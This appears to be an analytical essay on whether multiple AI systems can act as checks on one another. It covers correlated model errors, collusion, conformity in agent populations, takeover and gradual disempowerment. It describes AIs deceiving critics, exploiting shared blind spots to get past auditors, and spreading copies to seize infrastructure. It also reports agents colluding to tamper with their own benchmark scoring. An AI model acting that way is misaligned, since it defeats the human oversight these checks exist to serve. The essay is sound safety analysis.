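AI developers have good commercial reasons to look for faults in their rivals' models, and a customer can use one company's model to check another's work. If an AI began hiding money or copying itself onto other people's computers, AIs with other uses for the same resources would have a reason to expose it. A commenter on *Disjunctive AI scenarios* imagined an AI police force of specialised programs in every computer, which could practise on smaller problems, such as AI viruses, before anything very dangerous appeared. A new self-improving AI would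 then face equally fast defenders, and others would already have made the easy improvements.

The AIs might collude instead of checking one another, but Drexler thinks collusion is fragile. It is easiest among a few similar actors who deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some refuse to join in. To create the opposite conditions, he recommends having several different AIs propose answers to a question and several different critics look for faults in them. Each AI would be a fixed copy that keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it couldn't build trust with a partner. If each critic independently went along with a deception half the time, the deception would get past ten critics about once in a thousand attempts. Drexler adds that a superintelligent AI would work out that critics unlike itself existed and that deceiving them was too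 risky.

His design suits AIs that answer questions, but long-running agents that remember their partners bring back most of the conditions he wanted to avoid.

Evans and colleagues hope institutions can keep AIs in check. Developers often train models by having people rate the models' answers. The three researchers compare this to a parent correcting a child, and they don't think it can work for billions of agents. A court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and the researchers want similar roles for AIs. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while a court's AI reviews risk assessments made by an AI in the executive branch. Otherwise, they say, financial regulators will be relying on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI trading systems that collude.

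Evans and colleagues appeal to the founders of the United States, citing the 1788 *Federalist* essay on checks and balances. That essay calls dependence on the people the primary control on a government, and describes the checks between its branches as "auxiliary precautions". AIs don't stand for election, so people would need some other primary control over them. Evans and colleagues want humans to fill some of the roles in the institutions they propose, but humans may struggle to keep up with the AIs in the other roles.

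There is also a mathematical case for competition. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who consults several AIs, none of which has exactly her goals. One example is a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Suppose each company's AI rates drugs by how much they help the patient, but adds 4 points to its own company's drug.

| | Drug A | Drug B | No drug |
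|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Value to company A's AI | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Value to company B's AI | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Average of the two AIs | 8 | 10 | 9 |

If the doctor is choosing between the two drugs, the biases cancel out, and on average the AIs favor drug B by 2 points, just as the patient would. Collina and colleagues prove that when some weighted mixture of the AIs' aims matches the user's aims, as it does here, competition between the AIs can leave her about as well off as a single AI that shared her aims exactly. The precise result depends on what the AIs know and how she uses their advice.

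The last column shows that competition can't correct a bias both AIs share. The patient would be best off with no drug, but the average still favours drug B because both AIs are biased towards selling something. The proof also assumes that each AI's designer chooses a strategy separately, so it doesn't cover designers or AIs that make a deal.

To test the idea of a mixture, the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. They then reworded its instructions in 100 ways and looked for the mixture of the resulting judgments closest to the original ones. The best mixture was substantially closer than any single version. This is encouraging, but random rewording probably causes errors in many different directions, while training on the same data may cause errors that all lean the same way.

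### What a check requires

Suppose a chemical company's AI hides a leak, and a regulator's AI reviews the company's records. The regulator's AI will protect the people living nearby only if it meets five conditions:

1. It doesn't share the first AI's blind spots, so it can recognise that something is wrong.
2. Its aims differ enough that it doesn't want the leak to stay hidden too.
3. It is strong enough that the company's AI can't easily fool it or shut it down.
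4. It can act before the leak does its damage.
5. It has some reason to protect people. Otherwise it might ask for a share of the money the company is saving.

The fifth condition is easy to overlook because human auditors usually meet it by default. They face the same harms as everyone else, such as polluted drinking water.

More auditors help only if they fail at different times, because ten that always failed together would be no better than one.

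### Whether different models make different mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions and how 71 models answered a second set of 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 13% and 33%. Some of this agreement probably arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

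More worryingly, the more accurate models' errors were more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models become more similar as they become more capable. If this continues, the best AIs will become less useful as checks on one another. The same problem already affects models that grade other models. In the study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

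AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions that had already been settled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

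By a standard formula, *n* AIs whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) AIs with independent errors.

| Correlation between errors | 3 AIs | 10 AIs | 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2, typical of human forecasters | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.77, as in Spiro's test | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

By this measure, a hundred AIs as alike as Spiro's three would be worth hardly more than one. The true figure is probably less extreme, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. It isn't clear that the human figures were calculated the same way.

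*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.96, in daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks. When all three gave advice on the same stock in a calm market, the advice was unanimously "buy" 97% of the time, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. But Zhang counts only advice to buy or sell, so the comparison misses disagreement when a model's advice was to hold. DeepSeek's advice was to sell 27.5% of the time and Claude's only 1.8%, so the models were less interchangeable than the correlation suggests.

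In a study cited by *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), combining models made them fail together less often, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. The paper warns against treating different company names as evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping data and sometimes build on the same base models. In another forecasting test, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that most of the strongest models made very similar predictions, while Grok 4 and a specially trained open model differed more from the rest. A forecast from a model like these adds more than a second forecast from one in the main group.

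These tests all measure honest mistakes, so they bear on the first of the five conditions but not on aims, since two AIs could share every blind spot and still have opposite aims. But an AI that discovered a shared blind spot could use it to get past every auditor at once. People are a useful extra check for now because they tend to err differently. In Spiro's test, the crowd of human forecasters also had an error score about half that of the best model, though the models were not the latest.

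### Hall's cultural revolution

Hall, who also argued for trade between AIs, gave one of the earliest warnings about AI communities. In a passage quoted in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, he says that a community's actions follow from the ideas its members hold, and that AIs would develop and pass on ideas extremely fast. A "cultural revolution" could overtake a worldwide network of AIs in minutes, even at the communication speeds of 2008. Since people couldn't oversee this in real time, Hall thought they needed to understand how ideas spread among AIs and find ways to curb the excesses.

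The arithmetic of how ideas spread supports his view. If every AI that adopts an idea persuades one more AI each minute, the idea goes from one AI to a billion in half an hour. Among people who each persuade one more person a week, the same spread would take about seven months.

Researchers have since begun to study how groups of AIs reach agreement. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested four models by having 24 copies of each play a naming game. In each round, agents were paired and each chose one of ten names, gaining 100 points if their choices matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and didn't know it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one name by about the fifteenth round.

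Some names won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when the researchers tested a single agent, so testing agents one at a time would have missed this bias. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name. Depending on the model and the name, these committed agents had to make up as little as 2% or as much as 67% of the group to convert everyone else. Critics suggested that the models might be repeating what they had learned in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites in response the biases that appeared in groups of agents that had been unbiased individually.

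In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that a group can reverse its members' individual preference. With one pair of words, a single Llama agent favoured the first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. Larger groups were also more predictable. For another pair, the share of GPT-4o groups that chose the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. A developer could therefore better predict how a large group will behave by testing a large group before release than by testing only small ones.

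Names are harmless, so De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, come closer to Hall's worry by studying opinions. They simulated groups of 50 copies of a model. At each step they told one agent where all the others stood and asked which of two opinions it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted nearly every case:

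*P* = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

*P* is the probability that the agent chooses the first opinion, and *m* is the share of the group supporting that opinion minus the share supporting the other. The number *h* measures the model's own preference, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, so that an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If nearly everyone starts out supporting the second opinion, the group can stay that way, with more than 96% of agents backing it even though the model's own preference is for the first. With β still at 2, the group can no longer get stuck this way once that preference is strong enough that an agent in an evenly divided group would choose the first opinion about 74% of the time.

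Groups of Gemma 3 27B, one of the nine models, could get trapped on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. In one trial, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, which would be a very large infiltration, and later removed them, but the group never returned to its original opinion. On the choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels, where the model's own preference was strong, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

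So training can give some protection against Hall's revolution, if it produces preferences strong enough to resist the influence of many other agents. The agents exchanged no arguments or evidence, so the experiment left out most of what might change an agent's mind. De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" to mean contrary to the group's usual preference, which isn't necessarily harmful.

The committed agents' positions in the network also matter. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the naming game with 10,000 agents, some with far more connections than others. Committed agents typically had to make up only 3% of the population to overturn a convention when they held the best-connected positions, compared with 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least connected positions. An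 orchestrator that gives instructions to hundreds of other agents is well connected, so the network's operator should guard it most carefully.

Designers could also slow AI networks down. American stock exchanges automatically pause trading when prices fall sharply, which gives people time to think even though trading programs are much faster than they are. AI networks could have similar safeguards, such as a limit on how many agents can change their instructions in an hour. Monitoring AIs could trigger these safeguards as quickly as the other agents act, provided that the same revolution hadn't reached the monitors.

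All these populations consisted of copies of one model. A mixed population might be harder to sweep, but the evidence on shared errors suggests it could be less mixed than it looks. Agents have also cooperated outside such games. Passaro and colleagues mention about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that coordinated in July 2026 to tamper with the scoring of their own benchmark.

### Rivals with a common interest

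Even AIs that never collude can endanger people by competing, as Ngo's comparison with companies and chimpanzees in *AGIs as collectives* suggests. If one logging company spares a forest to protect its chimpanzees, another can cut it down and sell the timber. Similarly, an AI that takes care not to harm people may fall behind one that doesn't. The gap can become large if growth is fast. Suppose AIs double their resources every month, and caution makes one of them grow 5% more slowly. After five years, it will have an eighth of its less careful rival's resources.

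Collina and colleagues study a user who tries several AIs and signs up with the one that serves her best. They prove that competition for her business leaves her nearly as well off as a perfectly aligned AI would. Competition pushes AIs to please whoever gets to choose between them, so it protects customers for as long as they can switch. It does little for bystanders unless the law penalizes harming them. Competition between timber companies, for example, doesn't protect chimpanzees, because chimpanzees don't buy timber.

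Some people who expect several powerful AIs compare them to the colonial powers, which fought one another for centuries while dispossessing other peoples. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Their agreement resembles the deal Yudkowsky imagined between the paperclip and staple AIs.

The history of colonialism also somewhat supports premise 4. In the first half of the eighteenth century, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, kept much of their independence by playing Britain and France off against each other. Both empires wanted them as allies, or at least didn't want them on the other side. After France gave up Canada in 1763, the Haudenosaunee lost most of this leverage. The rivalry had protected them while both sides were strong and needed something from them. Rivalry among AIs could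 protect people in a similar way, but they would be unwise to expect that protection to last.

### Losing control slowly

A balance between AIs could also fail without any sudden leap in ability. Tomasik thinks an AI no smarter than a person might be able to take over human infrastructure if it could spread copies of itself over the internet. He expects that in a slow takeoff many comparable AIs might keep a balance of power "at least for a while". But he thinks one controller is likely to win in the end, because an AI could reprogram its subordinates to want to obey. Once in power, it would be unlikely to fall to a rebellion, which human rulers always have to worry about.

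A small risk adds up if the result is permanent. If the balance had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would be more likely than not to collapse within 35 years, and 87% likely to do so within a century. If AIs made political events happen ten times as fast, the risk that had built up over 35 years would build up in three and a half.

The risk might not stay constant, though, since a balance that survives its first few crises may become more stable. Tomasik notes that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and didn't use them to destroy the Soviet Union, although he thinks AI surveillance would make a monopoly much easier to maintain. He also counts a stable agreement between competing factions as a single controller. People could join such an agreement if they still had enough power when the AIs made it.

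*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI tries to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs gradually take over this work, those institutions need people less, and people lose influence. This doesn't require any single dramatic advance. Each step might look sensible to the person taking it, such as a manager who replaces a slow department with faster AIs.

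Checks between AIs are little use here, because the harm can happen without any AI breaking a rule. The labour department's AI could confirm that a company had treated every applicant fairly, and the company might still hire nobody. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as a multi-agent risk that no single agent or event causes. Its example ends with people unable to earn enough to meet their basic needs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) also describes harms that can occur without a dominant agent.

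One reply is that a slow process gives people time to object. They could tax AI companies or own shares in them to have an income without a job. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two of these gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', and notes that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A large enough backlash might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can avoid losing power by strengthening their influence early, though they expect this to take international coordination and much research. But shares and taxes help only if governments keep enforcing the rules that protect them, and by then AIs may be doing much of the governing.

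### Where more AIs help and where they hurt

Whether adding AIs makes people safer depends largely on how many of them it takes to do serious harm. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe alone, perhaps by releasing a pathogen, more AIs add to the risk unless the others are good at stopping attacks.

Suppose instead that a dangerous step needs the approval of three AI auditors, and that each wrongly approves it 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will approve it only once in a million times. If a tenth of each auditor's failures come from a flaw that all three share, they will all approve it about once in a thousand times. Three auditors are then about ten times as safe as one, but about a thousand times less safe than they would be if their failures were independent. A developer can check how close the failures are to independent by testing how often the auditors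 fail on the same cases.

If the AIs share an interest that conflicts with people's, having more of them may only change the form of the risk. Instead of one AI taking over, several might reach a settlement that leaves people worse off, or people might slowly lose influence. For the AIs' checks on one another to protect people, some of the AIs need to answer to people or care about them, and those AIs need enough power for the others to take them seriously.

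That last requirement makes premise 4 depend on the earlier premises. If capability grows very quickly, an auditor only a few months behind the AI it audits may be too weak to check it. Checks between AIs are therefore likely to work best in a slow takeoff, when people would also have more time to catch mistakes themselves.
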